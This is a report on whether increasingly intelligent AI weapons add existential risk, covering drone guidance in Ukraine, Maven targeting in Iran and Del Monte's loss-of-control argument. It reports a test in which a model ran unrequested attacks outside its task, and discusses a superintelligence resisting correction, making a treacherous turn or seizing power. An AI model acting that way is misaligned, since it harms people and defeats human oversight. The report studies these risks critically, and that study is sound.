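# Can AI weapons keep improving without existential risk? From smart weapons to superintelligent ones

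## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Armed forces have built computers into their weapons for decades, and the weapons have become steadily better at finding and hitting targets. This report asks whether weapons can keep growing more intelligent without putting human survival at risk, especially if the artificial intelligence (AI) that directs them one day becomes far more intelligent than humans. Louis Del Monte, a physicist who had developed microelectronics for IBM and Honeywell, gave the question its popular form in *Genius weapons* (2018) and called it "the most important question facing humanity".

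Taken literally, "without risking human extinction" rules out even existing arsenals, since a nuclear war carries some chance of extinction, though experts put it fairly low. It is more useful to ask how much risk more intelligent weapons would add, and whether governments could keep that addition small. Nobody can answer with a measured probability. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) points out that events of this kind have no precedent, so arguments about them have to be theoretical and estimates of their likelihood remain subjective.

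### Autonomy, intelligence and reach

"More intelligent" also needs clarifying, because a weapon can advance in three separate ways. Autonomy is what the weapon does on its own after someone activates it. Intelligence is how well it reasons, and over how wide a range of problems. Reach is what it can act through, from a single warhead to a country's entire network of forces.

A land mine has autonomy but no intelligence. Someone buries it and leaves, and a pressure plate sets it off, perhaps years later. Phalanx, the rapid-firing gun that warships use to defend themselves at close range, and Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, are more complex. According to Boyd, Conn and Trabucco (2025), in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry*, both can engage targets on their own once their crews activate them and allow it, but neither contains AI in the modern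 sense. The same is true of smart anti-ship mines. These weapons caused no worldwide alarm over several decades, even after catastrophic mistakes.

The opposite case is a system with a good deal of intelligence but no autonomy over the use of force, such as a general-purpose model advising a commander. A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task, and is usually built by a company for civilian use. When a commander asks it to compare two plans of attack, it may reason about logistics, weather and the enemy's likely reply, but no weapon fires until a person gives an order.

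Reach varies independently of both. Boyd and colleagues describe three arrangements. In a closed-loop system, a single weapon, such as a drone, navigates, finds a target, decides to attack, shoots and assesses the result. In a distributed system, a remotely piloted drone might recognise targets and pass them to software in a command centre, which chooses the best weapon for each of thousands of targets and sends a firing order to a missile battery. People at several points in that chain slow it down. The third arrangement replaces some of these people with an AI agent, a program that breaks a broad goal into tasks and carries them out. Commanders might tell it to establish air superiority, and it would then direct many aircraft, sensors and batteries to do so.

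| System | Autonomy over attacks | Intelligence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | Complete once laid | None | One explosive charge |
| Laser-guided bomb | None over the choice of target | Very low | One bomb |
| Phalanx or Patriot in automatic mode | High, within a defensive task | Low, with no modern AI | One ship's gun or one air-defence unit |
| General-purpose model advising a commander | None | Broad | None of its own |
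| AI agent with orders to win air superiority | High | Moderate or better | Many weapons and sensors at once |

An error by the agent in the last row could do far more harm than the same error by a single drone running identical software, solely because the agent has greater reach. Del Monte's scheme obscures such comparisons. He sorts weapons into a first generation of "smart weapons" and a second of "genius weapons", and puts his chapter on controlling lethal autonomous weapons under the second, as though autonomy were a stage on the way to superhuman intelligence. But a weapon can be autonomous without being intelligent, as a land mine is. Evidence that autonomous drones hit the wrong people is therefore weak evidence about what a superhuman strategist would do, and a government deciding whether to let a model fire weapons can learn little from how brilliantly the model plans.

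### Smart and autonomous weapons

A smart weapon uses sensors and computing to find or follow a target within a narrow task that people have set. Del Monte traces the public's idea of such weapons to the "smart bombs" that the United States dropped on Iraq in 1991, and he takes "smart" to mean artificially intelligent. That reading is generous by current standards, because a laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot of light that someone holds on the target, and the Pentagon classes it as a manually guided munition.

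An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This follows the definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012 and that many participants in the debate, including Del Monte, have borrowed. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared it with the 2023 version and found that officials had changed it only by dropping the word "human" before "operator". The current wording, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises.

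Autonomous weapons differ from smart ones in selecting their own targets. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US research organisation, therefore does not count "fire-and-forget" smart bombs as autonomous, nor loitering munitions (drones that circle until the moment to strike) when a person has picked the target beforehand. Del Monte makes the distinction less clear by reporting that "fire and forget" is military slang for autonomous weapons. Boyd and colleagues class one loitering munition, the long-serving Israeli Harpy, as basically autonomous, although its sensors cannot target people directly.

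The British Ministry of Defence drew the boundary elsewhere. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, recounts that in 2011 the ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction", which requires intelligence as well as autonomy. Phalanx meets the American definition but not the British one, so two governments could both promise never to field autonomous weapons and mean different things. A single weapon can also fit more than one of the Pentagon's definitions. Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds and whose category can depend on the mode its crew selects. The meaning of the term was still in dispute in July 2026, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons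 Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the Pentagon's definitions instead of replacing them.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, does not apply to mines or to autonomous capabilities in cyberspace. The cyberspace exclusion is important here because a general-purpose model could attack computer networks without controlling a gun or a missile. A state could therefore comply with the directive and still build the kind of system that worries Del Monte most.

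### Advice, and the human in the loop

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, plans or warnings to people who formally decide. How much those people decide in practice is contested. Common Dreams reports that the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, helped American commanders select 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Several officers can work in parallel, but at that pace, readers can't tell from the term "decision support" alone how much people decided.

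Soldiers and diplomats describe the person's place with the image of a loop, the repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting:

- With a human in the loop, a person starts each attack.
- With a human on the loop, the system starts attacks while a person watches and can stop it.
- With humans out of the loop, the system attacks and nobody is in a position to intervene, perhaps because the weapon is beyond radio contact or acts too fast.

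Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, described operators as already moving from "in" the loop to "on" it. American doctrine has since begun to anticipate the same move. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, quotes targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The principles treat "in the loop" as current practice and anticipate "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine concerns the future while the official was describing the present, and because the official's claim depends heavily on which decisions count as critical.

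Human control, in the broad sense, is the ability of people to understand, limit, predict and stop what a weapon does. There is no agreement on how much control is enough. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, but most of them need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming fire can skip that review. Outside the United States, the usual demand is for "meaningful human control". A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) called that phrase overly vague and proposed replacing "meaningful" with "mindful". Boyd and colleagues ask the more practical question of whether a person has to exercise control continuously, only at the moment of a strike, or earlier, when engineers are building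 the weapon. The answer affects whether a commander who launches a swarm beyond radio range still has control of it.

### Superintelligence as a weapon

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including strategy and research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Vold and Harris quote, defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and Del Monte uses almost the same words. Being superhuman at one thing is not enough, so the program AlphaGo doesn't qualify, because it could only play Go. It beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with a strategy no human had anticipated, and Boyd and colleagues report that military leaders want the same effect in war. The definition concerns only performance, so a system could meet it without being conscious, and even if its owners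 gave it no power to act.

Del Monte's "genius weapons" are weapons controlled by a superintelligence. The term "superintelligent weapon" also covers a superintelligence that a state uses directly as a weapon, for instance to break into an enemy's networks or invent new arms. We need the broader term because a rule about missiles and drones would not cover a superintelligence used this way. No state is known to have either kind of weapon.

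### Existential and catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term covers more than the extinction Del Monte asks about, because it also includes a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A catastrophic risk is a risk of an event that kills millions of people or more but from which humanity could recover.

Vold and Harris follow Bostrom in explaining the difference by two measures: scope, the number of people affected, and severity, how badly they fare. An existential disaster is extreme on both and affects all or almost all future generations. Nuclear war illustrates the gap between the two categories, because it could kill an unprecedented number of people, but experts think it is relatively unlikely to end the species. A weapon would have to reach every person on Earth to cause extinction directly,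 and nuclear explosions probably would not kill everyone. If extinction came, it would more likely follow over years, as land became uninhabitable and essential resources ran short.

Many arguments about AI weapons establish a catastrophic risk but are phrased in terms of extinction. Swarms of cheap drones that could massacre a city would be reason enough for a treaty. Showing that they threaten the human species requires a further step, such as a route from the massacre to general nuclear war, or a reason why the survivors could never recover. The computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguishes the two dangers in an AFP interview published on Space War. He expects unregulated autonomous weapons to bring devastation and horrific harm to civilians, and he attributes the possibility of extinction to AI systems much more intelligent than humans.

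### Four views, and the facts that divide them

Most answers to the question belong to one of four families.

- Ever more intelligent weapons end in the loss of human control, because a superintelligence with an arsenal could come to treat people as a threat and nobody could stop it.
- The danger comes before superintelligence, because much less capable systems could start or widen a war, a nuclear one included.
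- Weapons AI can keep improving safely, provided that armed forces test it properly and hold commanders responsible for what it does.
- Only certain uses must be ruled out, so governments should prohibit those and regulate the rest, which is the shape of the treaty that Human Rights Watch recommends.

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether a machine should ever decide to kill, but much of it is about facts. One factual question is whether greater capability makes a weapon easier to control, because it may recognise targets and follow instructions better, or harder, because people may no longer be able to predict what it will do. The case for safe improvement requires greater capability to make weapons easier to control at every level of intelligence, whereas Del Monte's argument only requires it to make them harder to control near the highest levels.

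AI's effect on nuclear war is also disputed. AI might make warnings more accurate, or it might give leaders less time to think and threaten the weapons a state would use to retaliate after a first strike. People who think the danger arises before superintelligence rely heavily on the second possibility. They also need to explain how such a war, or any other use of AI weapons, could wipe out humanity or make a tyranny permanent, since evidence of mass death isn't enough to show either.

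Another question is whether states can agree on limits and check that others keep them. They have been trying to settle this for autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Inspectors could count and destroy chemical stockpiles, but Boyd and colleagues observe that algorithms leave few physical traces. Anyone who wants to rule out particular uses has to show that compliance can still be verified. Limits on a superintelligent weapon would be harder to establish, because governments might need them in force before anyone had seen such a weapon operate.

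## What AI weapons could do by late 2026

By late 2026, armed forces were using AI mainly to steer drones onto targets and to help officers choose what to strike. Most public evidence about how well it works comes from the armed forces that use it and the companies that sell it. Several of the best-known statistics come from interviews or anonymous officials, so their reliability depends on the source.

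### Drones that complete their own attacks

Ukraine and Russia put AI on drones largely because of jamming. Many Ukrainian strike drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). It describes Russian jammers that cut a drone's radio link within roughly 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment, where the pilot needs it most. Signals can also arrive two or three seconds late, and hills or buildings may block them.

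Terminal guidance, which soldiers call "last-mile" guidance, lets software on the drone fly the final approach. The pilot flies to the area, searches the video for a target and locks onto it. The software then tracks that target through the video and steers the drone toward it. The drone no longer needs a radio link, so jamming around the target loses most of its effect. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test for reporters outside Kyiv, in which a pilot locked onto a moving car, let go of the control stick and left the drone to fly itself there. On that drone model, the software takes over for the last 500 metres.

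A drone flown this way is not an autonomous weapon, because a person picks the object to attack. The person chooses early, though. On some models the pilot can still make small corrections while the link lasts, but once jamming has cut it, nobody can call the drone off if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

These weapons have little intelligence. Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets so that they run on cheap chips. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, lists terminal guidance and target locking among the predictable, specific tasks that suit such models. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes the drone in the Kyiv test, compared the company's products to calculators.

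### Where the hit rates come from

Terminal guidance is widely claimed to raise a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The primary source is the CSIS study, which based these numbers on interviews, not on a count of launches and hits. Several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the numbers were correct, which is stronger evidence than a single manufacturer's claim.

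The study's own details make the size of the gain uncertain. A rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent is a 3.5- to 8-fold improvement, but the study summarises it as three- to fourfold. The starting point also depends on the pilot. Most FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50 percent, so for them guidance might only double the rate. And a success means reaching the tank or trench, not necessarily hitting it where the explosion would destroy it.

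Later reports have repeated the estimate without testing it. Breaking Defense (2025) combined the three-to-four-times figure with Ukraine's plans for mass production to get "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". RBC-Ukraine, citing the French newspaper Le Monde, reported that all of the first ten launches of The Fourth Law's system hit their targets. A system that hits three times out of four would hit ten out of ten about 6 percent of the time, so ten launches are too few to distinguish an excellent system from a good one. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes a more demanding test that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026. Each drone had to lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls.

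The evidence that guidance helps is much stronger than the evidence on how much it helps. How guidance defeats jamming is well understood, and both armies now use it routinely.

### How far guidance has spread

FPV drones began getting AI guidance on a large scale in 2025, and according to Trench Art, it reached mid-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. The Hornet, a longer-range loitering munition made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, can fly more than 200 kilometres, according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026). Ukraine's long-range drones also use AI to navigate. According to the defence ministry, cited in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), these drones compare roads, rivers and other features below them with stored satellite images, so they can find their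 way without satellite navigation.

| Period | Reported figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built | Study by CSIS |
| 2025 | Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought | Bondar's estimate of an unpublished goal, in Breaking Defense |
| June to August 2026 | Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets in Russia, most of them with AI guidance | One unnamed defence source, in Rozouvan |
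| January to September 2026 | Successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold | Ukraine's defence ministry, in Hindustan Times |
| October 2026 | Dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's drone | Reporting by NPR |

The figures support rapid growth but do not add up to a total, because they count different things (purchases, launches, successful strikes and units).

Air defence is also becoming more automated. In June 2026 a Ukrainian interceptor drone shot down a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) credited automation with 95 percent of the work. It is hard to know what that figure means, but a person still had to click. Ground vehicles lag behind aircraft. In December 2024 Ukraine carried out an attack using only unmanned vehicles and drones, all steered remotely by people. Militarnyi's *Achilles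 Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) later reported that a Ukrainian brigade and the company Tencore had tested autonomous navigation for a ground robot on a combat mission. The headline calls the test a world first, but nobody outside the project appears to have confirmed this.

### Drones that choose the target

On July 6, 2026, Russian operators sent about half a dozen small drones towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres behind the front. The drones had no radio link. According to Hindustan Times's summary of a New York Times investigation, software on one drone chose what to hit, most likely the station's propane tanks. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians. It was an autonomous weapon in the full sense, because people had chosen the area and the types of object to look for, but not the target itself.

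This is among the better-documented cases of the war. Specialists examined the wreckage, found no antenna for contact with an operator and read the code specifying what the makers had trained the drone to attack. However, they worked for or with one side in the war, and the intended target is still an inference. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) draw on the same investigation, so they do not corroborate it. Bondar told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. The headline of Dubow's *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (2026) makes a broader claim than that evidence supports.

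How often Russia uses such drones is less certain. Citing Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser on defence technology, UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* reports that Ukrainian forces detect dozens every day around Zaporizhzhia. In December 2026 Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, described AI-equipped drones striking Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv. Lee added, in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), that automatic target recognition still makes many errors. That fits Boyd and colleagues' explanation that military AI is unreliable because a model errs more often as conditions move away from its training data, and war keeps producing unfamiliar conditions. A count of "AI drones" can also mix different weapons. OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України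 ударні дрони з ШІ* reports that Lee distinguishes Russian drones that operate entirely on their own from others that combine automation with remote control.

Ukraine's defence ministry says a human decides to use AI guidance. Russian operators also decided to use the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, so the ministry's assurance does not establish who picks each target. The Hornet can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Rozouvan's source described most Hornet strikes as using AI "guidance and targeting", which leaves open whether a person marked the target each time. Anews says public information often does not show how far people were involved in an individual attack.

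### Target recommendations in Iran and Gaza

A target-recommendation system gathers images, radar signals, intercepted messages and other intelligence in one place. Recognition models mark objects that might be targets, and analysts check the labels. The software then ranks the aircraft and missiles within reach by distance, time and fuel, and an officer selects one and orders the strike. Afterwards, new images show the damage. People therefore decide, at least formally, whether the label is right, whether to attack and with what.

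The US military's Maven Smart System works this way. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. If that number has doubled every six months, as Palantir claims, it would now be about 80,000.

The claim that Maven helped select 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war goes back to a Washington Post report of March 2026. According to the version in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), the military used its most advanced AI "in order to strike" 1,000 targets. Common Dreams turned this into the stronger claim that the AI helped select them. Armed forces commonly prepare lists of fixed sites before a war, so Maven may have found some of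 the targets and only ranked others or matched them with weapons. Public sources don't show how many of the 1,000 targets involved each use.

Senior officials acknowledged that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). But the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how well Maven had performed.

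The scale of the bombing is better documented than Maven's share in it. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, which is consistent with a separate CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled down. Sources disagree about how exceptional the first day was. CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while experts cited by RTÉ put it at roughly twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

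Maven's largest effect may be to reduce the number of staff a campaign needs. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 war. That would explain how the gain could look small in total bombing but very large per planner. It also means fewer people look at each target. Officers supposedly review every target before a strike, but nobody has published how long the reviews took. It is also unclear whether AI contributed to the US strike that hit a school in Minab on the first day.

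Evidence from Gaza is thinner. Boyd and colleagues report that Israeli forces used AI to identify and locate Hamas leaders and command centres. An Israeli intelligence source, whom Common Dreams quotes second-hand, described an AI system called Habsora as part of a "mass assassination factory" that put quantity above quality. According to the same account, the high death toll resulted from commanders' choices, including using 2,000-pound bombs and letting fairly junior officers order attacks. The software could supply targets quickly, but people decided how many civilian deaths to accept, and the available evidence is not enough to separate the effects of the two on the death toll.

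### Programmes and budgets

American spending is the easiest to follow. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg announced in a memo that the Maven Smart System would become a "program of record", a status that signals long-term funding in the Pentagon's budget. CSIS reports that the budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management system. Because this figure is only a request and covers two systems that support decisions, it should not be used as a measure of American spending on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wants Maven to help connect sensors and commanders across all its forces and those of its allies. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon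 still had no framework to guide that wider effort.

Russia's production figures are more informative than its budgets. UA.News reports an estimate by Beskrestnov that Russia makes up to 3,000 jet-powered Shaheds a month, and also gives a figure of up to 4,000 jet-powered attack drones a month as of October 2026. Both figures come from an adversary of Russia and include drones without AI. Lee expects production to rise in 2027 and believes Russia wants to add AI to these drones and to cheap cruise missiles. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) identifies training, technology and partnership as the core drivers of the country's AI and unmanned systems.

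China is the hardest of the three to assess. Its 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", but the government does not publish a separate budget for autonomous weapons, and China has fought no recent war whose wreckage outsiders could examine. Its influence on other countries' programmes is easier to see. Ukrainian companies had to adapt when China banned selling key drone parts and microelectronics to Ukraine.

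### General-purpose models in headquarters

Maven's early recognition models could label a vehicle in a video but could not discuss a plan. That ability came with Claude, a general-purpose model from the American company Anthropic, after Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership in November 2024. Claude lets analysts question Maven in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said such models can look for patterns across thousands of detections, help interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. Klare adds that commanders can ask for a list of one kind of target, such as radar stations, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

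Batir's account is useful because he is named and worked on the system, but claims about how widely the military uses Claude rely on unnamed sources. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* reports that two of the Washington Post's sources said most US military units used Claude with Maven every day. Responsible Statecraft relays a Bloomberg report that Claude was central to Maven. An anonymous official credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, but no published measurement supports the number. Defense One (2026) warned that faster deployment could overwhelm planners' ability to check the data.

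Claude has no authority to fire weapons, but it can still influence an attack by leaving out information. An officer can reject a bad suggestion on the screen, but will have trouble noticing that a relevant warning or a safer option is missing.

Military use does not depend on one company. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their work for it, while OpenAI, Google and SpaceX agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* reports that Ukraine is developing its own planning software and that several units are testing SPECTR, which analyses battlefield data, is meant to anticipate Russian moves and gives commanders options. A senior Ukrainian air-defence officer believes that Russia also plans its air raids with AI, partly because he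 thinks such closely timed waves of drones would be hard to coordinate without it. This is his own assessment, and skilled human planners could produce the same pattern.

### Cyberattack

General-purpose models come closest to being weapons themselves in cyberattacks. A model can find a weakness, write the code to exploit it and run that code, using much the same skills that make it useful to ordinary programmers. A model that advises on an air campaign still depends on pilots and missiles to carry out its plan.

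Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined it with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or suppliers that they trust. Nobody had asked for the attack, which hit simulated targets outside the assigned task. The percentages therefore depend on both the models' ability and their tendency to try, and a model ordered to attack might succeed more often.

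*Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, classified GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI had first treated a newly launched model as High, the level below, only that February, and it did so as a precaution. OpenAI defined the levels and made the judgement itself, so the designation is not an independent measurement. But the company did act on it by making the public version of Astra refuse advanced cyber requests and limiting the full capabilities to a small group of testers. Both versions use the same underlying model, so little besides these restrictions separates the civilian product from the weapon-like one.

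There is no public evidence that any government or company has a superintelligent weapon. The autonomy spreading through the war in Ukraine depends on small models that recognise a vehicle or follow a moving object, while models that can reason broadly are used mostly by planners and analysts. Secret programmes may be ahead of what is public, but a large hidden lead in general-purpose AI seems unlikely, because the Pentagon relied on a single commercial supplier for Maven's language models, and a senior official there admitted that it could not easily switch to another.

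## The view that ever more intelligent weapons end in loss of human control

Del Monte's *Genius Weapons* argues, for a general audience, that a superintelligence in command of an arsenal could escape human control. Some academic versions of this argument omit his more doubtful assumptions and are harder to dismiss.

### Del Monte's argument

Del Monte sets out his reasoning in the book's introduction, which the blog post *Franken Science* (2020) reprints. With the details that reviewers report, it comes to four steps:

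1. The United States, China and Russia are competing to put AI into weapons, and no treaty stops them. They move from smart weapons to autonomous ones, and in the end to genius weapons.
2. Machine intelligence reaches the human level and later far exceeds it.
3. A superintelligent machine considers the human record of devastating wars and malicious computer viruses, either of which could damage it, and concludes that people threaten its existence.
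4. By then it already commands weapons, so it can act on that conclusion.

Del Monte is more cautious about the last two steps than a list of them suggests. In step 3, he asks whether superintelligences will view humanity as a threat and, if so, whether anyone should give them military capabilities. He also considers outcomes short of extermination, in which a machine might persuade people to enhance their intelligence with computers or upload themselves into programs, so that their survival depended on the machine's. He claims only that control of autonomous weapons would make it easier for a superintelligence to do away with humanity, and leaves open whether it would need them.

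To show that the danger is substantial, Del Monte cites a survey of experts at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk at Oxford. They put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent. The causes they named included superintelligent AI (5 percent), molecular nanotechnology weapons (5 percent) and wars (4 percent), and Del Monte says the great powers are now combining three of the four leading causes. But we can't infer how dangerous a combination would be from estimates for separate causes.

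Del Monte proposes systems that guarantee ultimate human control. PR Newswire's *New Book Reveals Arms Race for Genius Weapons* (2018), a press release issued for him, promises "concrete recommendations, founded in historical precedent" but lists none. He clearly has nuclear deterrence in mind as one precedent. In an interview with Emerj, an AI research firm, he said that fear of retaliation is part of the reason nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945, and that states using autonomous weapons indiscriminately should expect retaliation too.

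That might restrain governments, but it is much less clear that it would restrain a superintelligence. If step 3 is right, a threat of retaliation would itself give the machine a reason to strike first. Del Monte seems aware of this difficulty, since he credits human judgment as well as deterrence with preventing nuclear war, and asks whether superintelligences could replicate that judgment.

According to SFcrowsnest's *Genius Weapons by Louis A. Del Monte (book review)*, Del Monte also writes as though every AI system will incorporate Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the rules that govern robots in Asimov's science fiction. The reviewer doubts that the laws work, because they easily conflict with one another. The first law would also prevent a weapon from ever firing at an enemy soldier, because it forbids a robot to injure a human being.

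### From a state's war to the machine's own

Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, describe two ways a superintelligence could bring about a war for global domination. A state could use it to fight such a war, or the superintelligence could fight for domination on its own behalf.

A government would have obvious reasons to try to build a superintelligence. One system could improve its intelligence gathering, logistics, cyber operations and command all at once, and the first country to own one might be able to stop anyone else from building another. The owner and its allies might find this acceptable, but everyone else would see a serious threat, and a rival might attack before the system was ready.

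A machine fighting a state's war could come to fight for its own ends in two ways, one of which begins with political interference. If programmers have given the system goals meant to benefit all of humanity, a government locked in a rivalry will want it to favour its own country and will order changes. Carayannis and Draper argue that hasty changes would leave the system with contradictory goals and make it less cautious and more inclined to resist correction. A system taught to put one country's power first could also come to put its own power first. In a later chapter, *The challenge of advanced cyberwar and the place of cyberpeace*, Carayannis and Draper (2023) call such political interference "likely inevitable".

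The other way begins during the war. The system helps its owner at first, but when the owner becomes alarmed at how it is fighting and tries to restrain it, the system turns on the owner. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough. The danger would grow after a victory, because the defeated states could no longer help contain the winner's system.

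Both rest on a general claim that Carayannis and Draper take from the researchers Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger: a system that needs to go on existing, or whose goals cover the whole Earth, also has a reason to defeat its rivals. This applies even to a benevolent machine, because to protect everybody it would have to be able to reach everybody and to prevent other superintelligences from interfering.

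The argument about politicians is the most convincing, since it requires only that governments treat a superintelligence as they treat other strategic assets. The account of what happens inside the machine is much more speculative. Carayannis and Draper describe the altered system as distrusting its programmers and going through a "philosophical crisis", but this description is anthropomorphic and no experiment supports it. They also say that a superintelligence will almost inevitably become independent, whatever controls its makers build in, yet they hope that a peace treaty between states would influence its behaviour. If a treaty could do that, better-designed goals presumably could too.

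*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, describes a war between two military AI systems in which people are bystanders. An American system takes full control of national defence in May 2030. Within 12 hours, its Chinese counterpart rates the threat at nearly 100 percent and attacks. The two systems destroy each other and most advanced technology, which sets humanity back to the seventeenth century. This would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but people survive it and might rebuild.

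### Why a state would build a weapon it might not control

There is good evidence for the early part of Del Monte's first step. *Global, selective, or both?*, an article on cooperation in AI governance, reports that the US National Security Commission on AI explicitly argued that the United States could not afford to give up autonomous weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Del Monte also cites a poll of people attending the 2016 World Economic Forum. Asked who should defend their country in a sudden war, 55 percent preferred autonomous AI weapons to the sons and daughters of their community. Asked who they would rather be invaded by, 66 percent chose human soldiers. He takes the first answer as a sign of a worldwide desire for robots to do the fighting, but a poll at one elite gathering is weak evidence for that. Still, the two answers together illustrate the logic of an arms race quite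 well, because most respondents wanted these weapons for their own side and feared them in the hands of others.

However, a government that wants better weapons also wants them to obey it, so rivalry alone doesn't explain why states would build one they couldn't control. Vold and Harris explain this with two arguments from Bostrom. Some safety work may only be possible once a system is nearly finished, so a developer would have to pause when a delay would hurt it most, and in a close race a less careful competitor would overtake it. Safety measures may also make a system slower or less capable, which is hard to justify when the enemy's system has no such handicap. In both cases the developer accepts a risk of losing control because the risk of losing the race looks worse.

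A developer with a comfortable lead could pause without losing it, so the argument depends on how close the race is. Vold and Harris also conclude that cutting corners on safety is at most an indirect source of existential risk. It makes a loss of control more likely only if advanced AI is hard to control, which doesn't follow from the existence of a race.

### When machines might pass the human level

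The dates reviewers give for Del Monte's second step differ from those in his introduction. Kirkus Reviews reported that he expected a computer more intelligent than any human as early as 2050. In the introduction, he cites researchers who saw a 50 percent chance of AI equalling human intelligence between 2040 and 2050 and who expected superintelligence as early as 2070.

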